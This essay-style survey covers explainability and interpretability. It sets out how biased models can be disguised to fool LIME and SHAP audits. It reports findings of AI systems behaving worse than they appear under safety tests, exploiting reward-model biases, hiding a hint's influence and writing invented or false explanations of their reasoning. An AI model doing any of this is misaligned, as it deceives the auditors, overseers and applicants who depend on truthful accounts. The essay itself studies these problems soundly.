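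In the basic version of the test, LIME ranked an irrelevant fact as the most important in every case for the defendants and the communities, and in 91% of cases for the loans. SHAP did so in 84% of cases for the defendants, 100% for the communities and 85% for the loans. The disguise worked less often against SHAP when it used two irrelevant facts instead of one, succeeding 67% of the time for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The programs built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the openly biased ones. Those built to fool SHAP matched them in only 75% to 91% of cases, so the person using the disguise lost some of the biased decisions.

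Both methods are vulnerable because they test a program on artificial records, and the program can treat real people differently. Researchers are still working on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one, six years after Slack and colleagues published the attack. An auditor who has the real decisions can count how many people in each group the lender refused. The attack doesn't hide these totals, because the program still discriminates in its real decisions.

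Slack and colleagues wrote the programs themselves, so their results don't show that any lender has written such programs. The results matter most when the organisation explaining a decision has something to gain from the explanation. They matter less to an engineer using SHAP to find faults in her own model, because she has no reason to deceive herself.

### Using a model that people can read

Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Interpretable models are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the black box. After-the-fact explanations must therefore be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, it is wrong for the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases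 those are.

This criticism applies well to methods such as LIME that replace the model with a simpler imitation. It is less convincing against a counterfactual explanation, which makes a narrow claim that someone can check exactly. Rudin complains that such claims are too narrow to be of much use.

Rudin also points out that an imitation can reproduce a model's outputs by relying on different facts. The news organisation ProPublica built a formula that approximated COMPAS scores and included race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the explanation "because he is Black" could predict a defendant's score fairly well and still misstate how the program reached it.

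COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
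4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ sets the penalty for each added rule. At 0.005, another rule is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least half a percentage point. There are too many possible lists for a computer to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of them at once. It can then prove that it has found the best list. For the Florida data, this took less than a minute.

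*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) tested such lists on defendants whose data CORELS had not used to build them, across ten different splits of the data. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting its medium and high scores as predictions of an arrest. The difference is much smaller than the variation between splits, which suggests that they performed equally well.

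They were also each wrong about a third of the defendants. Matching COMPAS may mean only that nobody can predict much better from these records, or that COMPAS is not very good. According to Rudin, COMPAS is not really a product of machine learning, because experts designed it, and she thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy, which the defendant Loomis challenged in court, than against complexity.

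The rule list does not make the predictions fair. Both the list and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrest for Black defendants much more often than for white ones. The list never mentions race, but it relies on age and prior offences, which correlate with race in these records. But a defence lawyer can read and dispute the list, and a judge could see that it ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that.

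Simplicity also makes data-entry errors less likely. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. A rule list that uses only age, sex and prior offences has fewer entries, and the defendant can check all of them.

An interpretable model can be long. Rudin describes a loan program made of many grounds for refusal, such as having at least four bad past debts, or having a short credit history and at least one bad debt. The list might contain hundreds of grounds, but the lender needs to show a refused applicant only one that applies to her. That reason would be brief and exactly faithful to the model, which is not guaranteed when an after-the-fact method is used to give a full account of a black box.

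### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in which a group of American institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

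A less accurate system, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight into intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they survived more often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

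The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct this, but decided against the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. It might, for example, have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk, if pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could see and change.

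Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact, such as age or heart rate, plus a few terms for pairs of facts. Doctors can view each curve as a graph and redraw it if it makes no medical sense. Using 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, this model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two black-box methods based on large numbers of decision trees. On the much larger task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, its AUC came within 0.0002 of the best black box's.

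The model learned the asthma pattern again, but this time the pattern was visible. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. Another graph showed a gap in the heart rate data. The records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not measured it or had considered it normal.

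The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, which makes it much harder to take in than a list of three rules, but people can examine it one part at a time. Noticing that a curve is absurd still requires medical knowledge, and readers without it might have accepted the asthma rule as a discovery.

The case also complicates comparisons of accuracy. If researchers test a model on further patients from the same hospitals, the mistaken asthma rule improves its score, because those patients with asthma also received intensive care. On such data, a small lead for the black box may reflect patterns that would cause harm when the model is used.

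### How much accuracy does simplicity cost?

Rudin denies that people must generally choose between accuracy and interpretability, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Her theoretical argument is that many different models often fit the same records almost equally well, because the records are too limited and noisy to determine a single best model. She calls this collection of models the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models, which would be nearly as accurate as the others.

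Rudin presents this as likely, not proven. The indirect evidence is that quite different kinds of model often reach similar accuracy on the same table of data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Her team instead entered an interpretable model that did just as well as the black boxes, and won a prize. But even when a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard, and many organisations have no one trained to do it.

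Two equally accurate models can be wrong about different people. If both are right about 80% of applicants, a woman refused by one might have got her loan from the other. The explanation she receives describes the model that the lender happened to choose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared models of different types in cases where their predictions agreed, and found that the attributions used to explain them still varied with the type of model. An attribution is therefore a poor guide to what makes borrowers repay in general.

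Newer benchmarks have made Rudin's claim harder to defend as a general rule. In 2018 she wrote that no method clearly dominated on tables of meaningful facts. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, chosen from more than a thousand, in about 25 million runs. The best neural networks matched or beat boosted decision trees, which had long been the usual choice for such data. So did foundation models for small datasets, the best known of which is TabPFN. Such a model learns in advance from a huge number of other tables, mostly artificial. It then reads a bank's records together with a new applicant's and makes a prediction without the usual round of training.

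This makes the most accurate option more opaque. A pretrained model's weights were not learned from data on the bank's own borrowers, and the calculation behind one score can involve all the records the bank supplied. SHAP and counterfactual explanations still work on such a model, with the same weaknesses as before, but it has no compact formula to inspect.

A hospital or bank cannot work out from a benchmark's top-ranked black box how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a points table. An average over 51 datasets can include some where the gap is negligible and others where it is large. Even a small gap can matter, since one more percentage point of accuracy would give a lender that decides a million applications a year 10,000 more correct decisions.

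Rudin would reply that benchmarks hold the data fixed, while good analysts improve it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any given version of the data. The team gained far more by reading its models to find and correct false assumptions and errors in the records. The asthma case supports her, since ranking models by accuracy on the original records would not have revealed the problem. Engineers can also look for such errors by applying explanation methods to a black box, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the discussion groups. However, LIME shows only the patterns that mattered in the cases someone thought to examine, while a readable model shows all its patterns.

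One of Rudin's policy proposals would require any organisation that introduces a black box for an important decision to report how accurate the best interpretable alternative was. This would help settle the matter case by case, and it seems a reasonable demand for credit, courts and much of medicine, where simple models have often come close. If the black box turned out to be much better, everyone would know how much accuracy it added. A stricter version would ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model does equally well, although a company that profits from a secret model has little reason to search hard for an interpretable one.

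### Images and text

Rudin's argument is weakest for data such as images, which are not tables of meaningful facts. A single pixel means nothing, so a rule list that refers to pixels would be unreadable even if it worked. She accepts that neural networks have a large advantage here, but thinks engineers can still build them to be partly interpretable.

Rudin's main example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training photographs. The network calculates its answer by adding up these similarities, so the explanation is not constructed afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which her colleagues had derived them.

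But the network also learned what counts as similar, and that part remains as opaque as before. A birdwatcher can see which two heads the network matched, but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or the leaves in the background. The classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* has a similar limitation. It is designed to let people trace an answer to patches of the image, but this doesn't show them how the network used those patches. Rudin makes the same criticism of saliency maps, using a picture of a dog for which the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical.

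No simple model can replace a language model. A points table can estimate whether someone will repay a loan, but it cannot summarise a contract or answer a patient's question. If the final output is a score, a lender could have a language model extract a few facts from bank statements and then score those facts with a points table. The applicant could check the facts against her statements and follow the calculation herself. For other tasks, people have to study the language model's network or rely on the explanations it generates.

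## How far can researchers read a neural network from the inside?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a trained neural network. LIME and SHAP measure how a program's output changes when its inputs change, while these newer methods examine the numbers the network calculates between input and output. A developer can record all of these numbers, but it is hard to find out what they represent.

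Researchers may find that a network represents a concept, such as Texas. They may also show that the concept helped produce a particular answer, or even that nothing else important did. A method can show one of these without showing the next.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one of the units that make up a layer of a network, and the number it calculates is its activation. The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that give it a high activation and see what they have in common.

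Studying individual neurons worked fairly well on image networks. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, and showed that the car neuron relied on wheel neurons responding to the area just below it in the picture. When his company, Anthropic, turned to language models, it found a few neurons that were just as clear, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

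An invented layer with only two neurons can show how the sharing works. Suppose the network needs to represent three concepts, and gives each a pattern of activations across both neurons:

Texas = (1, 0), music = (−0.5, 0.87), apology = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three patterns are evenly spaced around a circle when drawn as arrows from its center. For a text about music in Texas, the first two add up to (0.5, 0.87), and later layers can still detect which two concepts are present. If all three were present at once, they would cancel out to (0, 0) and the network would lose that information. This seldom matters, because any one text involves very few of the concepts a network has learned. But someone who studied only the first neuron would find that all three concepts affected it, and could not give it a sensible name.

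### Sparse autoencoders

To separate the concepts again, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It represents those activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection. The word has a different meaning in feature attribution, where features are inputs such as the entries on an applicant's form.

The procedure has four steps:

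1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations in one layer. Each piece of text gives a list of numbers, x.
2. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, f, with one entry for each feature, and sets negative entries to zero.
3. It multiplies each feature's pattern by its entry in f and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction of the original list, x̂.
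4. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activations. The second adds up the entries in f, which penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every text, and nobody could read the result.

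The sparsity penalty also weakens the reconstruction. In the invented layer, if λ is 0.2, the best description of a text about Texas alone sets the Texas feature to 0.9 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is a tenth too weak. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a limited number of the largest features, but they lose whatever the discarded features would have described.

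A text about music in Texas causes a different problem. Describing its activations with two features, each set to 1, incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth feature with the pattern (0.5, 0.87), it can describe the same activations with a penalty of λ. It will tend to learn this "music in Texas" feature, although the network in this example has no such concept, because the penalty is lower for shorter descriptions, whether or not they use the network's own concepts.

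The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or, increasingly, another AI system reads the texts that activate each feature and writes one. Researchers can then test the label by turning the feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Amodei describes as medium-sized. This is good evidence that researchers can find concepts in large commercial models. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If he is right, the features found cover at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

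### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features does not show which of them affected an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's smaller commercial model at the time. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

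The researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace the original neurons. To find these features, they trained a network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to predict what the neurons pass on to later layers. They then calculated how much each active feature added to or subtracted from later ones, removed the connections that made little difference, and grouped similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the next word.

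In the Austin graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features that make the model more likely to output "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

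The swap is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step, because memorising a sentence about Dallas would not explain why California features produce California's capital. But alongside this step, the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Saying that the model worked out the state first is therefore faithful but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

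The replacement model also leaves some things unexplained. Where its activity differs from the original's, the researchers add a correction they cannot interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it there.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small part of what the model did. In one example, the model wrote a rhyming couplet, and features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word. The researchers found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead,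 or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word.

The method also takes a lot of work. An experienced reader can sometimes spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, but checking it against the original model can take longer. Each graph explains the model's choice of only one word or part of a word. Reading the graphs for an answer of 300 such pieces would take 300 to 600 hours, and most would probably not give a satisfying explanation. A researcher would instead choose the few words that decide the matter, such as "refused" in a letter about a loan.

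### Words that a model is ready to use

Anthropic's researchers took a faster approach in a paper from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for concepts that a model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect what the model outputs now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

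J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the list of numbers the model holds at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, which removes effects peculiar to any one of them. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its numbers by J(ℓ) and use the model's own last step to convert the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are the reading, so nobody has to label millions of features first.

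When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

They repeated the swap on 50 factual prompts that each required an unspoken step. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. This extends the Dallas result to bigger models and many more prompts, but 30% of the swaps still failed on Sonnet and Opus.

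The lens can describe at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. To find out whether the rest mattered, the researchers built a fuller representation of each unspoken step without the lens. They then split it into the part the lens could describe and the remainder, and swapped each separately on 90 prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of trials in which the answer changed as predicted |
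|---|---|
| The word as the lens represents it | 60% |
| The part of the fuller representation that the lens can describe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens's part held fixed | 6% |

The remainder was much larger but had less effect, and it worked mostly by changing the part that the lens can describe. For this kind of reasoning, the lens seems to capture most of what matters. Another experiment shows why a reading still needs such tests. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside it. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks but affected only the first.

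Besides showing concepts that play no part in a decision, the lens can fail to show information that shapes one. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept some track of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when someone asked how long a line was.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), also published by Anthropic, collects outside reactions to the paper. One of the commentators, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion weights that anyone can download, and confirmed the main claims. His replication matters because Anthropic had been studying its own models, whose internals outsiders cannot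 inspect. He also found that as few as ten short texts are enough to build the lens.

Nanda distinguishes methods that find the variables in a computation from methods that find the algorithm. The lens is the first kind. It can show that 21 and 42 came before 49, but not how the model added or multiplied. It also works best for concepts that a single item in the model's vocabulary can express, so it will miss some concepts and misname others.

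### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Researchers can use the same methods on networks that don't process language. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades uses a blood sample to estimate whether someone has Alzheimer's disease. The sample contains millions of loose DNA fragments, and nobody knew which of their properties the classifier relied on.

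Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company, which sells interpretability tools and services, tried to find out. Its researchers first trained simple programs to predict known properties of a fragment from the activations in Pleiades's last layer. The programs succeeded for length and for methylation, a chemical mark. The activations therefore contained this information, but the classifier did not necessarily use it.

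They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length. This was surprising because earlier Alzheimer's research had focused on methylation.

To test the idea, Goodfire built a separate model that people can read. Goodfire started with seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. It kept the 11 that were most consistently useful across repeated samples of the training data, which came from 81 people, and combined them by logistic regression. On 25 people from a different study, the model had an AUC of 0.78. Similar models based on methylation or on the types of cell the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54, little better than guessing.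 A model that used all three kinds of features reached 0.84.

These figures come from only 25 people, so they are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, which overlap considerably. Fragment length might also reflect how laboratories collected or processed the samples, much as the asthma rule reflected how hospitals treated patients with asthma. Using people from a separate study makes this less likely but does not rule it out, and Goodfire says that only laboratory work can establish a biological mechanism.

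The readable model also can't prove that the explanation of Pleiades is faithful. It shows that fragment length carries information about the disease, which would be true even if Pleiades didn't use it. The evidence about Pleiades itself comes from the nine features. All of this concerns the classifier's general behaviour, so explaining why a particular patient's sample came back positive would require an analysis of that sample, which the published work doesn't include. The 11-fact model could provide an exact explanation if doctors used it for her diagnosis instead.

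Goodfire produced a hypothesis worth testing, which was what Prima Mente needed, since it had thousands of possible signals and limited laboratory time. Narrowing them down took specialists, and Goodfire's scientists joined Prima Mente's team for the project, according to *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*.

### When simpler methods do better

Sparse autoencoders have worked less well when researchers already knew what they were looking for. In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that a linear probe had recognised harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders had. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, which researchers fit to examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

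Nanda and his colleagues have since argued for what they call a pragmatic approach. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe this as choosing specific problems and measuring progress on tasks that stand in for them, instead of only trying to reverse-engineer the network. Orgad and colleagues take a similar view, and complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. They cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which prompting and further training often beat these methods at steering a language model's behaviour.

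These results count against the claim that reading a network is the best way to control it, but they are less relevant to its value for finding problems nobody has thought of. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already suspect what the probe should detect. Lindsey and colleagues defend their graphs on these grounds, arguing that the right hypothesis is often harder to think of than to test. The Alzheimer's project supports their argument, since simple probes found both length and methylation in Pleiades, but only the autoencoder suggested that length mattered more.

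In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make the network itself easier to read by training small language models in which most of the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark, they could isolate a circuit small enough for a person to follow. This comes closer to Rudin's proposal to build models that people can read from the start. But these models take much more computing power to train than ordinary ones of similar ability, and they are tiny compared with commercial systems. Studying them also doesn't explain the models people already use.

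Orgad and colleagues see access as a further obstacle, because most methods require a model's weights and activations, which many companies do not release. In 2025, Anthropic released software for drawing attribution graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), but outsiders can use it only on models whose weights are public. The people best able to check an explanation of a leading commercial model usually work for the company that sells it.

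### Ruling out other causes

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and a regulator suspects that the model rejected an applicant partly because of her district. If researchers find a feature that represents the district, and the model approves her application once they suppress that feature, the regulator has good evidence that the district mattered. The regulator learns much less if they find no such feature, because the model may represent the district in a way their method misses, or infer it from other details in the application.

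Researchers can show that a cause was at work with one successful experiment, but to rule out other causes they need a nearly complete account of the computation, which no current method provides for a large model. The replacement model in the Dallas example includes corrections that nobody can interpret, and the Jacobian lens showed no numbers while the model was keeping track of line length. Some tests on the original model are also less independent of the graph than they look, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the activity in the earlier layers fixed, so any effects in those layers are bound to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

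They say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, they would become only slightly more confident that it was safe, because the method could easily have missed the problem. A year later, Orgad and colleagues still described verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even when its weights are public.

Researchers can find concepts in the largest commercial models they have tried, and AI systems now do much of the labelling. Researchers can also explain part of how such a model reached some answers, mostly short factual ones, though each graph takes an hour or more of expert time. Nobody has shown for any commercial language model that an explanation included everything important. It may be possible to show this for a simple task in a very small network, but a loan decision is far more complex.

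### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was aiming to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. More cautiously, he bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which he compared to an MRI scan. The 2027 date was a goal he thought necessary because AI was advancing so fast, and missing it would not refute his prediction.

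The target does not require a complete account of a model. A doctor can find most tumours without understanding every cell, and a tool could detect most cases of deception without explaining how a model does arithmetic. Researchers may therefore still be able to reach the target even though they have not ruled out other causes.

Researchers have made progress towards this. Before Amodei wrote, Anthropic had one team plant a fault in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In the 2026 experiments, the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" inside a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers. In another model that was disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During safety tests, it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and when the researchers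 removed these representations, the model could behave worse. A model may therefore look safer than it is when it detects that it is being tested, and reading its activations can reveal this.

But in several of these cases, the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew what a correct finding would look like. Showing that a tool detects most problems requires knowing how many there are, including the ones nobody planted. None of the studies described here measures what share of a commercial model's problems a tool detects.

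Nanda expects the lens to be moderately useful for auditing Google's Gemini models, mainly by suggesting possibilities auditors might not have considered. He also expects many false alarms, would not be surprised if it was no help in any given investigation, and does not expect it to reliably flag everything important. "Basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar," he adds. Amodei's bar is lower, since it requires reliably detecting most problems rather than all of them, but a method that may not help in a given investigation doesn't meet that bar either.

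By mid-2026, Anthropic had tools that detect some problems in its largest models, but it had not shown that the tools reliably detect most of them. It seems unlikely to show this by the end of 2027, because it would need both better tools and a convincing way to count the problems they miss. It is still possible, since the lens is a considerable advance on the hand-drawn graphs of 2025.

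## Can AI systems explain themselves?

Experts need an hour or more to trace how a language model chose a single word. It would be much easier to ask the model, which will answer "Why did you refuse this application?" in seconds and in plain English. Most leading systems are now reasoning models, which also write a chain of thought, the text a model produces as working before it answers. A bank could keep that text on file with every decision.

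The model writes both texts one piece at a time, as it writes everything else. Developers first train it to continue text that people have written. They then usually reward it for answers that people, or a program imitating their judgments, rate highly. They also reward reasoning models for correct final answers. None of these steps checks whether an explanation matches the calculation behind the answer, so a model can learn to write useful or convincing explanations without learning to write faithful ones.

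An explanation that comes after an answer cannot have caused it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses it as input when calculating the answer, so it can be one of the causes, though not necessarily the main one.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of a false explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Attribution graphs show that it takes two routes at once. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other works out only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these lead to 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model describes the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

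When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but it doesn't match the graph. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to calculate them internally without examples to copy. Nothing in training forced its explanations to match its calculations.

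A chain of thought can be equally misleading. The researchers gave the model a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it cannot compute without a tool. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so when the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the graph.

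### Planting a hint

Most researchers cannot draw such graphs for commercial models, so they test chains of thought by adding a cue to a question that could influence the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed the models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

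Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran the test as follows:

1. They asked the model a multiple-choice question, such as which culture of temple-mound builders lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answered "Mississippian".
2. They asked again, adding that a Stanford professor thought the answer was "Hohokam". They kept the case only if the model switched to the professor's answer.
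3. A second language model read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged that the professor's opinion had changed the answer. Merely repeating the opinion did not count.

The two versions of the question differ only in the cue, so a changed answer is good evidence that the cue was a cause. It isn't proof, because the models also changed 1% to 5% of their answers without a cue, though the reasoning models typically changed 10% to 30% with one. A few of the chains of thought that failed the test may therefore have had no influence from the cue to acknowledge.

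Anthropic ran a similar test in April 2025 with six kinds of hint, and Young later used the same six on 12 models whose weights are public. The table shows how often the models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer.

| Test | Model | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans, professor's opinion | DeepSeek V3, not a reasoning model | 7% |
| Chua and Evans, professor's opinion | DeepSeek R1 | 59% |
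| Anthropic, six kinds of hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, six kinds of hint | DeepSeek R1 | 39% |
| Young, six kinds of hint | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young, six kinds of hint | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

Reasoning models did much better than older, non-reasoning models, and some recent ones acknowledged most hints. But the rate depends heavily on the hint. R1 acknowledged the professor's hint in 59% of cases, but only 25% when a small black square marked the suggested option. When models changed their answers after a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost none gave the user's doubt as the reason.

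The results also depend on who judges the reasoning. Young used three methods to classify 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to the user's own opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than by chance. Small differences between models in such tests therefore mean little, though the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large to be due to the judge alone.

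A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. In Young's test, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, based on a keyword count, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models recognising the hint's influence and suppressing mention of it. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the working.

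### What a missing hint proves

A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still be accurate about the steps it includes. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, and a text that describes them one after another has to leave some out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had more computation.

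This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a lie, but it doesn't excuse the false arguments that models sometimes write. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, according to Young. Instead, they often invented justifications for the wrong answers, as the Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

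An omission can also do as much harm as a false statement. If a bank's language model rejects an applicant because a branch manager wrote "I'd turn this one down" in her file, but its chain of thought mentions only her income and debts, she will not learn about the comment she most needs to challenge.

Planted hints are artificial, and most point to wrong answers. Models may acknowledge helpful hints less often than harmful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also describes unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings, so the problem is not limited to tests with planted hints.

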